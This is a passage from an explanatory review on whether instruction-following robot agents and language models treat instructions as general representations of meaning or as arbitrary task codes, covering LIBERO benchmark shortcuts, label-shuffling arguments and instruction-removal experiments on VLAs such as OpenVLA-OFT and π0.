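# Do agents use language as a general task representation or as a code for trained tasks?

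## Agents that take instructions, and the worry about what they learn

A language-instructed agent is a computer program or robot that takes a request in ordinary words and acts on it. Researchers have built such agents for simulated rooms, kitchens and real robot arms, and mostly judge them by how often they carry out the request.

Suppose engineers train a robot arm on the sentence "pick up the red ball", and afterwards it picks up the red ball every time. The robot may know what "red" and "ball" mean, but it could also succeed by reaching for the left side of the table, if the ball always lay there in training, or by treating the whole sentence as a signal to run one fixed routine. To find out which, the engineers have to ask for a blue ball or a red box, or move the ball. The difference matters in practice because the words "red" and "ball" appear in thousands of other requests, which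 a robot that had learned only the fixed routine couldn't follow.

### From a sentence to a movement

A neural network works on numbers, so the sentence first has to become a vector, a list of numbers. The crudest way is a one-hot label, which has one position for each possible task or object, with a 1 in the position that applies and a 0 everywhere else. *Learning Invariable Semantical Representation from Language for Extensible Policy Generalization* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2022) uses objects of six colours and four shapes, and one part of its agent picks out an object with a one-hot vector of 24 positions. This vector identifies the object but carries no other information about it. Any two different one-hot vectors are √2 apart, so the vector for the red ball is no closer to the one for the red box than to the one for the grey door.

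A word embedding is a vector that an algorithm learns for a word from large amounts of text, based on which other words appear near it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "scorpion" and "spider", which should get similar vectors because both occur near words like "venomous". A program that has only seen "spider" classified as an arachnid then has a fair chance of classifying "scorpion" correctly. A sentence embedding represents a whole sentence in the same way. Engineers can get one by running a small network over the word vectors in order, or they can take it from a pretrained language model such as BERT, which has already learned to predict missing words in a large body of text.

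The policy then takes the sentence vector and the camera image as input. It is a learned function, π(a | o, l), that gives the probability of action a given observation o and instruction l. Ways to combine these inputs include using the sentence vector to scale and shift the features that the network has extracted from the image, or feeding the vector into a transformer (a network in which every piece of the input can influence every other) alongside the pieces of the image.

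The two main kinds of training are reinforcement learning and imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries things out and receives a reward when it succeeds, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. In imitation learning, the algorithm adjusts the policy until its actions match those in recorded demonstrations. Neither objective has a term for meaning. The agent receives a reward when its gripper holds the right ball, or reduces its copying error by moving its arm as the demonstrator did. If two policies score the same, the objective does not favor the one with a concept of a ball.

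Most recent robot policies in this literature are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA starts as a vision-language model, trained on many images paired with text, and becomes a policy through further training on robot demonstrations. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the usual setup in simulation, in which the model receives the instruction as a text prompt along with camera images and outputs seven numbers that drive the arm. This repeats until the task ends. The original vision-language model can often name a red ball in a photograph, but whether that ability still affects the arm's movements after robot training has to be tested on the arm.

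### LIBERO and what its scenes give away

Much of the evidence about VLAs comes from a single simulated benchmark, LIBERO. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) originally built it to study robots that learn tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Each of its 130 tasks comes with an instruction and 50 demonstrations, which people recorded by steering the simulated arm.

The simulator determines success by checking facts about the scene. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", it checks that the top drawer is open and that the bowl is inside. The check does not depend on why the robot reached for the bowl.

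The tasks fall into four suites:

- **LIBERO-Spatial** has ten tasks, and in all of them the robot puts a black bowl on a plate. There are two identical bowls, and the instruction picks one by its place, for example "between the plate and the ramekin".
- **LIBERO-Object** has ten tasks in which the robot puts a grocery item in a basket. The item changes: ketchup, butter, orange juice and so on.
- **LIBERO-Goal** has ten tasks in one scene, with a cabinet, a stove, a wine rack, a bowl and a few other things. The robot has to open a drawer, turn on the stove, push the plate, or reach some other goal.
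- **LIBERO-100** has 90 short tasks and ten long ones. The ten long tasks go by the name LIBERO-Long, or LIBERO-10 in LIBERO's *Code Structures*, the documentation of the software.

According to *DIVA* (2026), papers on VLAs normally report results on 40 tasks: the Spatial, Object and Goal suites plus the ten long tasks. Agents commonly get fifty attempts per task, and the attempts begin from start states supplied with the benchmark.

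How much the scenes differ between tasks determines what a high score can mean. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a later study of the benchmark's weaknesses, defines a task as an instruction l, an environment e (the look of the scene, its objects and where they start) and a test G that returns 1 when a state satisfies the instruction. If each training environment comes with only one instruction, the image is enough to determine what to do, and a policy π(a | o) that never receives the instruction can score as well as π(a | o, l). If several instructions share one environment, the policy has to use the instruction, but only enough to tell the training instructions apart.

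Published descriptions of the scenes do not agree. Liu and colleagues and *DIVA* both describe each suite by what it is meant to exercise, such as spatial relations in Spatial and object recognition in Object. *ActDistill* (2025) says that LIBERO-Object randomises textures and clutter in every episode, with targets such as a bowl or an apple. That looks like a mistake, because the ten Object targets listed in *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) include neither a bowl nor an apple. The saved start states also record only positions and velocities, not textures.

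Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe the suites by what varies between tasks. In Goal, one scene supports ten goals. In Object, each target comes with its own arrangement of distractors, so the arrangement predicts the task. In Spatial, the ten tasks share a goal and differ only in where objects start, which makes the instruction redundant.

*LangForce* (2026) checks this directly by training a policy on all four suites with the images but no instruction, and comparing it with an ordinary VLA. If the scenes identify the tasks, the policy without instructions should do well, and on three suites it did. On Goal it fell to 9.8%, about as expected from a policy that picks one of the ten goals and sticks to it.

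Allada, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, found another regularity in the positions of the objects. For each task, they measured the smallest circle that contains every starting position of the target in the saved start states. The Object tasks are supposed to draw the target's position from a square 5 cm across, but in six of the ten tasks it never moves, and in the other four it varies by less than 2 cm. The ten targets occupy just two places on the table, 22.1 cm apart, with five tasks at each. So a policy could learn "ketchup" as the name of a place. Allada and colleagues say that this is an opportunity for a shortcut, and that they have not observed a trained policy taking it.

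The table puts the two measurements side by side, with success rates from *LangForce* and start positions from Allada and colleagues.

| Suite | What changes from task to task | Success with images and instruction | Success with images alone | Mean radius of the target's start positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Layout, and which of two identical bowls to move | 97.8% | 90.2% | 2.15 cm |
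| Object | Grocery item and the distractors around it | 98.8% | 99.6% | 0.30 cm |
| Goal | The goal only, in one shared scene | 97.4% | 9.8% | 1.48 cm |
| Long | Objects, layout and goal | 92.0% | 86.0% | 3.10 cm |

Given these results, a high score on Object is almost no evidence that a policy understands language, and high scores on Spatial and Long are weak evidence. Goal is the exception because a policy must use the instruction to do well there, though ten arbitrary labels would be enough to distinguish its ten goals.

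The Object scenes could have supported a harder test. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) lists six things in each scene that a person could sensibly ask for by changing only the noun in the instruction, but the standard tasks include a request for only one of them.

The problem is not limited to LIBERO. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the block-handling tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, another simulated collection, that some of its test scenes are based on. Each task has one fixed goal, and its instructions all reword that goal, so a policy never needs the instruction to choose between objects.

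### The hope and the worry

Researchers give agents sentences, even though a number would select the task just as well, because sentences share parts. Luketina and colleagues argued for using language in a 2019 survey, when agents trained by reward needed millions or billions of attempts and often failed on tasks only slightly different from the ones they had practised. They hoped agents could gain some of the same benefit that people get from using language to pass on abstractions and plans. A sentence can state a goal ("go to the door on the far side of the room"), a constraint ("avoid the scorpion"), or a fact about the world, such as that scorpions are fast. A language model that has already learned from text that keys open doors might spare the agent from finding this out by trial and error.

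One method in the survey encourages reuse by training the instruction vectors to respect analogies, so that "visit X" stands to "visit Y" as "pick up X" stands to "pick up Y". If the vectors have that structure, an agent that can visit both objects and pick up X may be able to pick up Y when asked, even if nobody has asked for that before. Luketina and colleagues therefore expected an effective agent to cope with instructions it had not met in training. This was a research programme more than a finding. Most of the work they reviewed used artificial sentences from simple templates, and they still considered grounding, the linking of words to things in the agent's surroundings, a significant unsolved problem. VLAs have since put the pretraining half of the programme into practice.

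The worry is that an agent can take in sentences without gaining any of this. Li and colleagues (2022) write that when language is only an additional input, "the agent may leverage language as trivial coding of a task". The sentence would then be a task code, a label that selects a trained behaviour, and any other distinct label would work as well. Their milder concern is that an agent may learn part of what the words mean, but in a way that is neither stable nor general. There is then no guarantee that the agent can extract that meaning and reuse it elsewhere.

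The two concerns are separate, since an agent could escape one and not the other. For example, an agent might go to balls when asked for balls, which takes more than matching a sentence to a routine, but fail when the walls look different from those in training. Li and colleagues give an example closer to pure memorisation, in which an agent that has to pick up a ball stores several successful routes and never forms the concept of a ball. They blame the usual design, in which one network maps the instruction and the current state straight to actions and nothing in training rewards a representation that still works when the surroundings change. They propose putting a layer of reusable subgoals between the instruction and the actions.

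Li and colleagues cite two papers for the "trivial coding" sentence, one by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni from 2018 and one by Qian Liu and colleagues from 2020. Both test whether a network that receives a written command can produce the right sequence of symbols when familiar words appear in new combinations. Neither involves an agent acting in a scene for reward. They give a reason to suspect that networks do not take sentences apart in the way people do, but they do not show that an agent in a scene treats its instruction as a label. Li and colleagues wrote "may", which is about as strong a claim as those citations support.

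The LIBERO paper includes a more direct test, although it was designed to answer a different question. Liu and colleagues trained the same robot learner on the ten long tasks four times, changing only the source of the instruction vector. Three versions used the real sentences, encoded by BERT, GPT-2 or CLIP (a model trained on images and captions). The fourth used BERT to encode a string such as "Task 5" instead of the sentence. The learner was trained on the tasks one after another. Its average success on each new task while learning it was 0.48 with BERT's encoding of the real sentence and 0.50 with the task number alone. None of the differences between the four versions was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues suggest that the embeddings were working as a "bag-of-words that differentiates different tasks".

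This is some evidence against the hope that Luketina and colleagues expressed. Real instructions repeat words across tasks, so a learner that reused those words should have had a head start on the later tasks, but three runs per version showed no sign of one. However, the learner mostly didn't need to read the instructions, because the scenes in LIBERO-Long largely identify the task, as the later experiment without instructions showed. The learner was also a small network trained on 50 demonstrations per task, which differs greatly from a VLA that has been trained on large amounts of images and text before it controls a robot arm.

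## How a task code differs from a general representation

Liu and colleagues trained a robot learner that did as well with "Task 5" as with a full sentence. Other agents may get more out of their instructions, but finding out how much more requires definitions that an experiment could test.

### Two ways for a sentence to steer an agent

Suppose training covers n instructions, l₁ to lₙ. The policy uses them as a task code if it amounts to n stored behaviours and a way of looking them up:

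π(a | o, lᵢ) = βᵢ(a | o)

In a task code, βᵢ is the behaviour stored for instruction i, and the words of lᵢ only identify i. If the engineers had replaced the n sentences with n other distinct strings before training, the agent would have learned the same n behaviours.

The replacement has to come before training. If someone swaps two instructions after training, an agent that uses instructions as a code and an agent that understands every word will both do the wrong task, so the swap can't distinguish them. An agent that changes its behaviour when the instruction changes may therefore still be using a code.

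An agent that uses language as a code can still perform each task skilfully. Given "pick up the red ball", it could find the ball anywhere in the room and grasp it in any position. The instruction is still part of a code if the agent can't use any of that skill for "pick up the red box". Some engineers build codes on purpose. Luketina and colleagues describe designs for small vocabularies in which each task description has its own sub-policy. Such a design is sensible for a machine with ten fixed jobs.

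In a general representation, words keep their contribution to behaviour when the rest of the request changes. "Red" steers the agent towards red things in "pick up the red ball" and also in "push the red box". Having a separate vector for each word is not enough for this, because a network can hold one vector for "red" and one for "ball" and still use the pair as the key to a lookup table. What counts is how the agent behaves on requests that differ from its training, and they can differ in four ways:

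- Wording: the agent learned "pick up the red ball" and now has to "grab the ball that's red".
- Combination: it learned "red" with boxes and "ball" with blue balls, and nobody has asked it for a red ball before.
- Scene: the request is familiar, but the walls, the clutter or the ball's position are new.
- Task: it has only ever fetched red balls, and now has to put one behind a door.

An agent can be general in one of these ways but not in another, and each kind of generality is a matter of degree. A lookup table that stores forty phrasings for each entry can handle a fair amount of rewording but no new combinations. A program that takes a colour number and a shape number can handle every combination of the two but can't interpret a word such as "crimson".

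The intermediate cases are also the most numerous. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) counts them in a toy world with four objects and four possible messages, where there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to assign a message to each object. Eight are compositional, meaning each part of the message stands for one feature of the object. Sixteen are holistic, meaning every object has its own message but the parts of a message mean nothing by themselves, as in a task code. Four give every object the same message. The other 228 are in between.

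### The relabelling argument

The case that an agent can succeed in training with nothing more than a code rests on three premises.

1. Training covers a finite number of instructions.
2. The policy is flexible enough to hold a separate behaviour for each one.
3. The training score depends on what the agent does in each task, and the text of the instruction does not enter into it.

Write Jᵢ(β) for the score that behaviour β earns on task i. The training score is the average over tasks:

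J(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Jᵢ(π(· | ·, lᵢ))

Because the policy can hold a separate behaviour for each instruction, the best score comes from choosing the best behaviour for each task independently:

max J(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ max Jᵢ(β)

Shuffling the instructions among the training tasks, so that "pick up the red ball" now goes with opening a drawer, would not change the best possible training score. A top score therefore doesn't distinguish a policy that uses the meanings of the words from one that would have done as well with shuffled instructions.

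This is a claim about the evidence, and a fairly narrow one. It concerns the best score that any policy could reach on the training tasks. It leaves open how quickly training gets there, which of many equally good policies training finds, and what that policy then does with a new instruction. (Tests are finite too, so a determined sceptic can always propose a larger table.)

### An example with 24 instructions

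A world with six colours and four types of object, like the one Li and colleagues (2022) used, allows 6 × 4 = 24 instructions of the form "go to the red ball". An agent with a code needs a table entry for each instruction, while an agent that knows the words needs ten meanings, six for the colours and four for the types, and a rule for combining a colour with a type.

Suppose the agent is now trained on 18 instructions, with six held out: red ball, purple ball, green box, yellow box, blue key and grey door. Every colour still occurs in three training instructions and every type in at least four, so the agent has seen all ten words. Each test scene shows two objects, one of them correct, so guessing scores 50%.

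An agent that uses language as a code gets all 18 trained instructions right but has no entry for the other six, so it guesses and is right half the time. If a tester mixed all 24 in equal numbers, the agent would score 87.5% and could be mistaken for a good agent with a few weak spots. Only its score on the six held-out instructions would show that it was guessing on them.

Even that score can mislead if the tester picks the second object at random from the other 23. An agent that has learned the type words but ignores colour can then identify the target by type alone unless the two objects share a type, which happens only 5 times in 23. The table gives the expected scores on the held-out instructions.

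| What the agent has learned | Second object random | Second object has the same colour | Second object has the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code for the 18 trained instructions | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The four type words only | 89% | 100% | 50% |
| The six colour words only | 93% | 50% | 100% |
| All ten words | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An agent that uses only half of each phrase can thus score about 90% on combinations it has never seen. The tester can detect this only by including some second objects that share the target's colour and others that share its type.

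### Why a code is possible but not inevitable

The relabelling argument relies on sentences being interchangeable tokens, which they aren't in real training setups. A network might learn differently from real sentences than from shuffled ones for at least three reasons.

One is that sentences share words, and so do their vectors. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, worked out what this does in a simplified model, where the input representation stays fixed and training adjusts only a linear readout. Their inputs have separate components, such as a colour and a type, and two inputs are more similar the more components they share. For inputs with two components, they proved that the trained model's output on its training examples has the form

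f(red, ball) = f₁(red) + f₂(ball) + f₁₂(red, ball)

The last term is a memorised correction for that particular pair. It lets the model fit any training set, including one with shuffled labels, so the premise about flexibility holds. A pair that never occurred in training has no such correction, so the model can only add up the terms it learned for the two words. If the labels were shuffled, that sum would be useless, although the training score would be just as good.

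In the 24-instruction world the sum could be enough. Suppose a network scores each object in view against the instruction. Training on "go to the red box" has taught it to pair "red" with red things, and training on "go to the blue ball" has taught it to pair "ball" with balls, so it has the terms it needs to rank a red ball first. Lippl and Stachenfeld identify two ways a model can still fail when instructions share words. In a "memorization leak", the model memorises part of its training data even when it has found the right rule. In a "shortcut bias", it picks up accidental correlations from the combinations in the training set. Some tasks are also impossible in principle for a model of this kind. For example, it cannot learn that A matches B and B matches C and conclude that A matches C. The theory is about simplified models, but Lippl and Stachenfeld found that it captured how convolutional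 networks, residual networks and Vision Transformers behaved on similar tasks.

*Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure* reports that structured labels also helped a recurrent network trained from random weights. The network learned to name scenes in an artificial language and to pick the right scene for a name, and it generalised more systematically when the language was more compositional.

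Pretraining also creates asymmetry. A pretrained encoder already represents "grab" and "pick up" similarly, and if the sentences were shuffled among the tasks, similar sentences would no longer be matched to similar tasks.

Training may also be biased towards simple solutions. In the 24-instruction world there are 24!, or about 6 × 10²³, ways to pair sentences with objects one to one, and specifying one of them takes about 79 bits. Only 6! × 4! = 17,280 of these pairings give each colour word one colour and each type word one type, so specifying one of those takes about 14 bits. *Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (2023) proves more generally that any compositional mapping has much lower Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces it) than a typical one-to-one mapping without that structure. *Learning Dynamics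 of Deep Learning* connects this kind of simplicity with faster learning. If training tends to find simple solutions first, it should find the ten word meanings before the 24-entry table.

But simplicity can also lead an agent to ignore language, because the simplest policy doesn't use the instruction, like the four mappings in the toy world that give every object the same message. Training rules out that policy only if ignoring the instruction lowers the agent's score, and in most LIBERO suites it does so only slightly.

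### Agents trained on sentences and on arbitrary labels

Training the same agent once with sentences and once with meaningless labels directly tests whether sentences help. Silva, Moorman and colleagues (2021) did this in *LANCON-LEARN*, using a simulated robot arm and ten tasks that share few skills. Each task had five different commands. The main version started with pretrained word vectors, which a small recurrent network combined into one vector per command. Other versions used word vectors that started out random, a pretrained BERT encoder, one random vector per task, or a one-hot label. The researchers trained every version by imitation and again by reinforcement learning.

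They then tested the agent on six new tasks, chosen because they require skills it had practised. In the "soccer" task, for example, an agent that can push other objects has to push a ball. The table shows success on each of the ten training tasks and the average over the six new ones.

| Form of the goal | Imitation, training tasks | Imitation, new tasks | Reinforcement, training tasks | Reinforcement, new tasks |
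|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command, pretrained word vectors | 66% | 71% | 38% | 49% |
| Command, random word vectors | 54% | 42% | 28% | 22% |
| Command, BERT | 42% | 37% | 35% | 34% |
| One random vector per task | 49% | 29% | 35% | 29% |
| One-hot label | 59% | 34% | 36% | 15% |

With reinforcement learning, the main version and the versions with the two kinds of arbitrary label score within three points of each other on the training tasks, as expected from the relabelling argument. On new tasks, the gap is 20 points or more. Silva and colleagues found that the agents with arbitrary labels treated every new task as a button to press. That works well on tasks with buttons, and all five versions trained by imitation scored 100% on pressing the button of a coffee machine.

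Much of the advantage came from pretraining. Without pretrained vectors, a word like "ball" that was missing from the training commands had a random vector, and the agent's success on the soccer task when trained by imitation fell from 70% to 8%. But pretraining wasn't sufficient, since the BERT version scored 0% on that task and on two other pushing tasks. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their agent needs new commands to be fairly similar to old ones. They also observed that the vectors for "open the door" and "open the drawer" moved apart during training, because the two tasks need different movements. This is evidence against a general use of words, since the command vectors were coming to reflect the movements more than the shared word "open".

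A comparison on real robots gave similar results. In *BC-Z*, Jang, Irpan and colleagues (2022) trained a robot arm on 100 tasks with 25,877 demonstrations. On training tasks, it succeeded 42% of the time with one-hot labels and 40% with sentence vectors. On new tasks, it succeeded 32% of the time with sentence vectors, whereas a one-hot label for a new task contains no information about what to do.

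Instead of a sentence, the same robot could also take a video of a person doing the task. When Jang and colleagues trained the video encoder only on the robot's copying error, its vectors overfitted to the opening scene and generalised poorly. They got better-organised vectors by adding a training term that pulls each video's vector towards the vector of the matching sentence. This term makes the text part of the score, contrary to the premise, so shuffling the sentences would change what the encoder has to learn.

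### Fifty tasks for a small network

The most detailed comparison comes from neuroscience. Riveland and Pouget (2024), in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, trained a recurrent network on 50 simple laboratory tasks. The network receives stimuli that each have a direction and a strength, and must either respond in some direction or not respond. In one task it responds towards the stronger of two stimuli, and in another towards the weaker. In a third it responds to the first stimulus only if it was stronger than the second.

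All versions of the network perform the same 50 tasks but differ in the input that identifies the current task. One version receives an arbitrary vector for each task, at right angles to all the others, which is a task code by construction. Another receives a combination of ten vectors that describe the task's structure, such as "weaker" rather than "stronger". The rest receive written instructions through a pretrained language model with fixed weights. Each task has 15 phrasings for training and five for validation.

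Riveland and Pouget trained each network on 45 tasks and tested it on the other five. These are the average scores on the first attempt.

| Task information | Correct on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary vector per task | 39% |
| GPT-2 | 57% |
| Word counts only | 64% |
| BERT | about 66% |
| GPT-2, large version | 68% |
| CLIP | 68% |
| SBERT (BERT with further training on how sentences relate logically) | 79% |
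| SBERT, large version | 83% |
| Hand-coded structure | 88% |

The 39% is higher than chance because all the tasks share some rules, such as waiting for a signal before responding. Sentences more than doubled that score, and the best language model came within five points of the hand-coded vectors. Word counts, which contain no grammar, gave more than half of the improvement, since knowing whether an instruction contains "stronger" or "weaker" helps a lot in these tasks. The hand-coded vectors scored highest without any language, so performance depends on structure that matches the tasks, and sentences are one way to supply that structure.

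Riveland and Pouget then tested whether the networks used the meaning of the instructions. They showed a network the stimuli for one new task with the instruction for another, and performance fell most in the networks that had scored best. In a harder test, they held out four to six tasks from the same family, so the network had few similar tasks to learn from. The large SBERT network still scored 71%, against 72% for the hand-coded structure. The two SBERT networks also scored 97% and 94% on phrasings they had not met, which is evidence that they generalize to new wording as well as to new tasks.

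In Riveland and Pouget's main experiments, a single linear layer connects the language model to the network. When they replaced it with several nonlinear layers, which can fit more complicated relationships, performance on new tasks fell. They attributed this to overfitting on the training tasks. The added flexibility gave the policy more room to store separate behaviours, and this seems to have made it use language more as a code.

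Inside the large SBERT network, the step from a "respond to the stronger" task to its "respond to the weaker" counterpart went in about the same direction for both types of stimulus. This was true even for a "weaker" task that the network had never practised, on which it scored 82%. The network with arbitrary vectors had no such direction for the new task and scored 22%, and the one with large GPT-2 scored 6%. Across networks and tasks, a measure of this regularity correlated with success on new tasks (r = 0.61). The regularity built up gradually inside the language model in the SBERT networks, but in the others it mostly appeared in the linear layer trained on the tasks.

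In a final experiment, one network worked out a task from feedback alone, put it into words, and passed the words to a second network. The second network scored 93% with these instructions when it had trained on all the tasks, and 78% when it had not trained on the tasks described. When Riveland and Pouget gave it the first network's internal task vector instead of the words, it scored 31% and 28% in the same two conditions. The two networks had the same design but different weights, so the vector was a code that worked only in the first network.

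The stimuli in these tasks are directions and strengths, which makes the tasks easier because the network never has to find an object in a scene, such as a ball on a cluttered table. The study shows that sentences can organise skills a network has already learned, but it provides no evidence about linking words to objects in a scene.

### Language models with the wrong instructions

Language models once did surprisingly well without an instruction that described the task. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested whether models could judge if one sentence follows from another. They wrote over 30 templates for the sentence pairs. Some described the task ("Are we justified in saying that…"). Some asked for a different task, such as judging whether the text is sports news. Others added an unrelated remark, for example about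 boiling bonito flakes, or added nothing.

Models trained on a few examples, up to 256, learned just as fast with an irrelevant remark as with a proper instruction. This held for every model tested, the largest being GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. T0++, a model trained on many tasks with written instructions, scored 78% without any examples when the template contained the question "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper instruction. It would have scored 52.7% if it had judged grammar instead.

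The added text still affected the models' performance, which was much worse without it. Each model also did worse with at least one kind of misleading template. The answer words had a large effect, unlike the words that described the task. After 32 examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered one model's score by 22 points.

T0++ scored 72% when its only "instruction" was a complaint about inflections in Middle English. Webson and Pavlick found it hard to imagine a person doing the same, and took this as a sign that models don't use instructions the way people do. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave the same kinds of items to paid online participants, who scored 79% with the same sentence. People who get no usable instruction apparently guess the obvious task, so doing well with an irrelevant prompt is no evidence of a code.

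People and most models responded differently to misleading instructions. Webson and colleagues chose sentence pairs for which the stated task and the usual task have opposite answers. People mostly did the stated task. T0++ and Flan-T5, both trained on written instructions, tended to do the usual task whatever the prompt asked for, and GPT-3.5 had a weaker tendency to do the same. GPT-4 behaved more like people, though its results varied a lot between prompts.

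Later tests build on this idea of asking for something that goes against habit. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) uses eight kinds of request that are rare in assistants' training data, such as asking for a text with three deliberate typos. The reasoning is that a model can't have a stored response to such a request, so it has to work out what to do from the words.

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, applied the idea to five Qwen3.5 models with between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters. They asked each model to answer multiple-choice questions correctly, and then to answer the same ones incorrectly. They also asked for the opposite of a text's sentiment, and for twice the answer to a sum. Among the items a model gets right when asked normally, they measured the share on which it still returns the normal answer when asked for something else.

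On reading-comprehension questions, that share was 96% for the smallest model, 98% for the 2-billion-parameter model, 81% at 4 billion, 25% at 9 billion and 4% at 27 billion. The small models behaved as if the question format meant "give the right answer", and the word "incorrectly" changed almost nothing. In the largest model, the word had its normal effect. Even 27 billion parameters is modest for 2026, so the older finding that models follow the familiar task regardless of the prompt looks out of date for capable models.

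Larger models did not always do better, however. On one set of arithmetic problems, the largest model returned the undoubled answer 18% of the time, against 5% for the next largest. Wording also mattered a lot for mid-sized models. Farajidizaji and Raina phrased each request in three ways. When they asked the 9-billion-parameter model for the opposite sentiment of financial news, its failure rate averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across phrasings.

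## Instructions that the agent ignores

The small language models that kept giving right answers when asked for wrong ones were ignoring one word of the request. A robot policy can ignore the whole sentence. This is a different failure from using the sentence as a task code, because a code still needs the instruction to select a behaviour. An agent that ignores its instructions does the same thing whatever the sentence:

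π(a | o, l) = π(a | o) for every instruction l

Few policies fit this equation exactly, and a policy can ignore instructions in one scene and follow them in another. When a policy ignores instructions, it is usually because the scene alone is enough to identify the task. An agent takes a scene shortcut when it does the task usually trained in that scene, whatever the instruction.

### How a scene makes the instruction redundant

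*LangForce* traces the problem to how people collect robot data. An operator typically performs one task over and over in a fixed scene, so images showing a cabinet are almost always paired with the instruction "open the cabinet". Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, also blame one-sided demonstrations. They suspect the architecture too, because an instruction takes up a few dozen of the model's input tokens, while the images take up hundreds or thousands.

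*LangForce* expresses the cause as a bound from information theory. Let v be the image, l the instruction and a the action. The entropy H(l | v) measures, in bits, how uncertain the instruction still is to someone who has seen the image. H(l | a, v) is the uncertainty that remains once that person has also seen the action. The difference between them is the conditional mutual information I(l; a | v), the amount that actions and instructions reveal about each other beyond what the image reveals. The entropy of a set of distinct sentences can't be negative, so

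I(l; a | v) = H(l | v) − H(l | a, v) ≤ H(l | v)

If each scene has one task, the image determines the instruction. H(l | v) is then 0 bits, and so is the mutual information.

If a scene has ten equally likely tasks, as in LIBERO-Goal, H(l | v) is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the robot's actions make clear which of the ten goals it is pursuing, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is the full 3.3 bits. It is 0 if the robot does the same thing for all ten.

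Most real datasets fall in between. In one experiment, Fang and colleagues gave a robot 20 demonstrations of one task in a scene and one demonstration of each of two others. The entropy of the task in that scene is about 0.53 bits, and a policy that always did the common task would match 20 of the 22 demonstrations.

*LangForce* overstates its result when it concludes that a bound of zero prevents the model from learning any dependence on language beyond what the image captures. The bound describes the pairs of images and instructions in the data, and it doesn't determine what a policy will do when given a new instruction in a familiar scene. Training in a scene with only one task favours neither using the instruction nor ignoring it, so pretraining or experience in other scenes could still determine whether the policy uses it.

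The relabelling argument applies to mutual information as well. If engineers replace every instruction l with a distinct string f(l), the probabilities stay the same, and entropy depends only on probabilities, so

I(f(l); a | v) = I(l; a | v)

Ten distinct nonsense strings would carry the same 3.3 bits as the ten sentences in LIBERO-Goal. A method that raises the mutual information can therefore stop a policy from ignoring its instructions, but it can't by itself turn a code into a general representation.

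### Taking the instruction away

Researchers can test whether an agent ignores its instructions by removing them. Training a policy without instructions shows how much of the task an agent can infer from the scenes alone, while removing them from an already trained policy shows how much that policy depends on them.

*LangForce* tests a policy trained without instructions. On LIBERO, only the Goal suite needed the instruction. On RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark with 24 tasks, success was about 44.6% without instructions and 47.8% with them. In two of the five task groups, the policy without instructions did better. Both overall scores are low, though, so many of the failures probably come from clumsy handling, which would hide some of the benefit of knowing the task.

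A third experiment used BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two large collections of real robot demonstrations in varied scenes. The policy without instructions had a copying error of 0.13, over 60% higher than the ordinary policy's 0.08, so the instructions were helping. *LangForce* nevertheless calls the two errors comparable and takes them as a sign of shortcuts even in diverse data. When the researchers moved the policies to SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the training images, the one without instructions almost never succeeded, while an ordinary policy trained on the same collections succeeded 55.2% of the time. This shows that visual shortcuts fail when the scenery changes, and suggests that the ordinary policy relied substantially on its instructions.

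Fang and colleagues took three VLAs that other groups had fine-tuned on LIBERO and tested them without the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT has 7 billion parameters and outputs several future movements at once. π0 has 3 billion and produces its movements by gradually refining random noise. π0.5 is a later version of π0, pretrained on a broader mix of data, including data that doesn't come from robots. The table gives success rates.

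| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Present | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% | 69.1% |
| π0 | Present | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% | 94.2% |
| π0 | Removed | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% | 18.5% |
| π0.5 | Present | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
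| π0.5 | Removed | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% | 51.7% |

OpenVLA-OFT on Object is as clear a case of ignoring as one could ask for, since its score moved by 0.2 points. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, a study of how VLAs cope with altered conditions, also found that blank instructions hardly affected it on that suite. (They mention a serious loss only on Long, which is hard to square with the collapse on Goal in the table.)

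Without language, π0's success rate falls to 18.5%, although Fang and colleagues write that all three policies keep a high success rate. π0 may depend on the words, or an empty instruction may be so unlike its training data that it disrupts the movements. Removing the instruction can therefore show that a policy was ignoring it, if the policy performs as well as before, but a drop in performance doesn't establish that the policy understands language.

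Researchers had seen a similar result in text games, with a different cause. In *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games*, Tuli, Li and colleagues (2022) studied GATA, an agent that chooses from a list of written commands and tracks the game's state in a graph. In the cooking games, the agent is told to open a cookbook, which contains the recipe for that game. It earns points for collecting and preparing the right ingredients, but none for opening the book.

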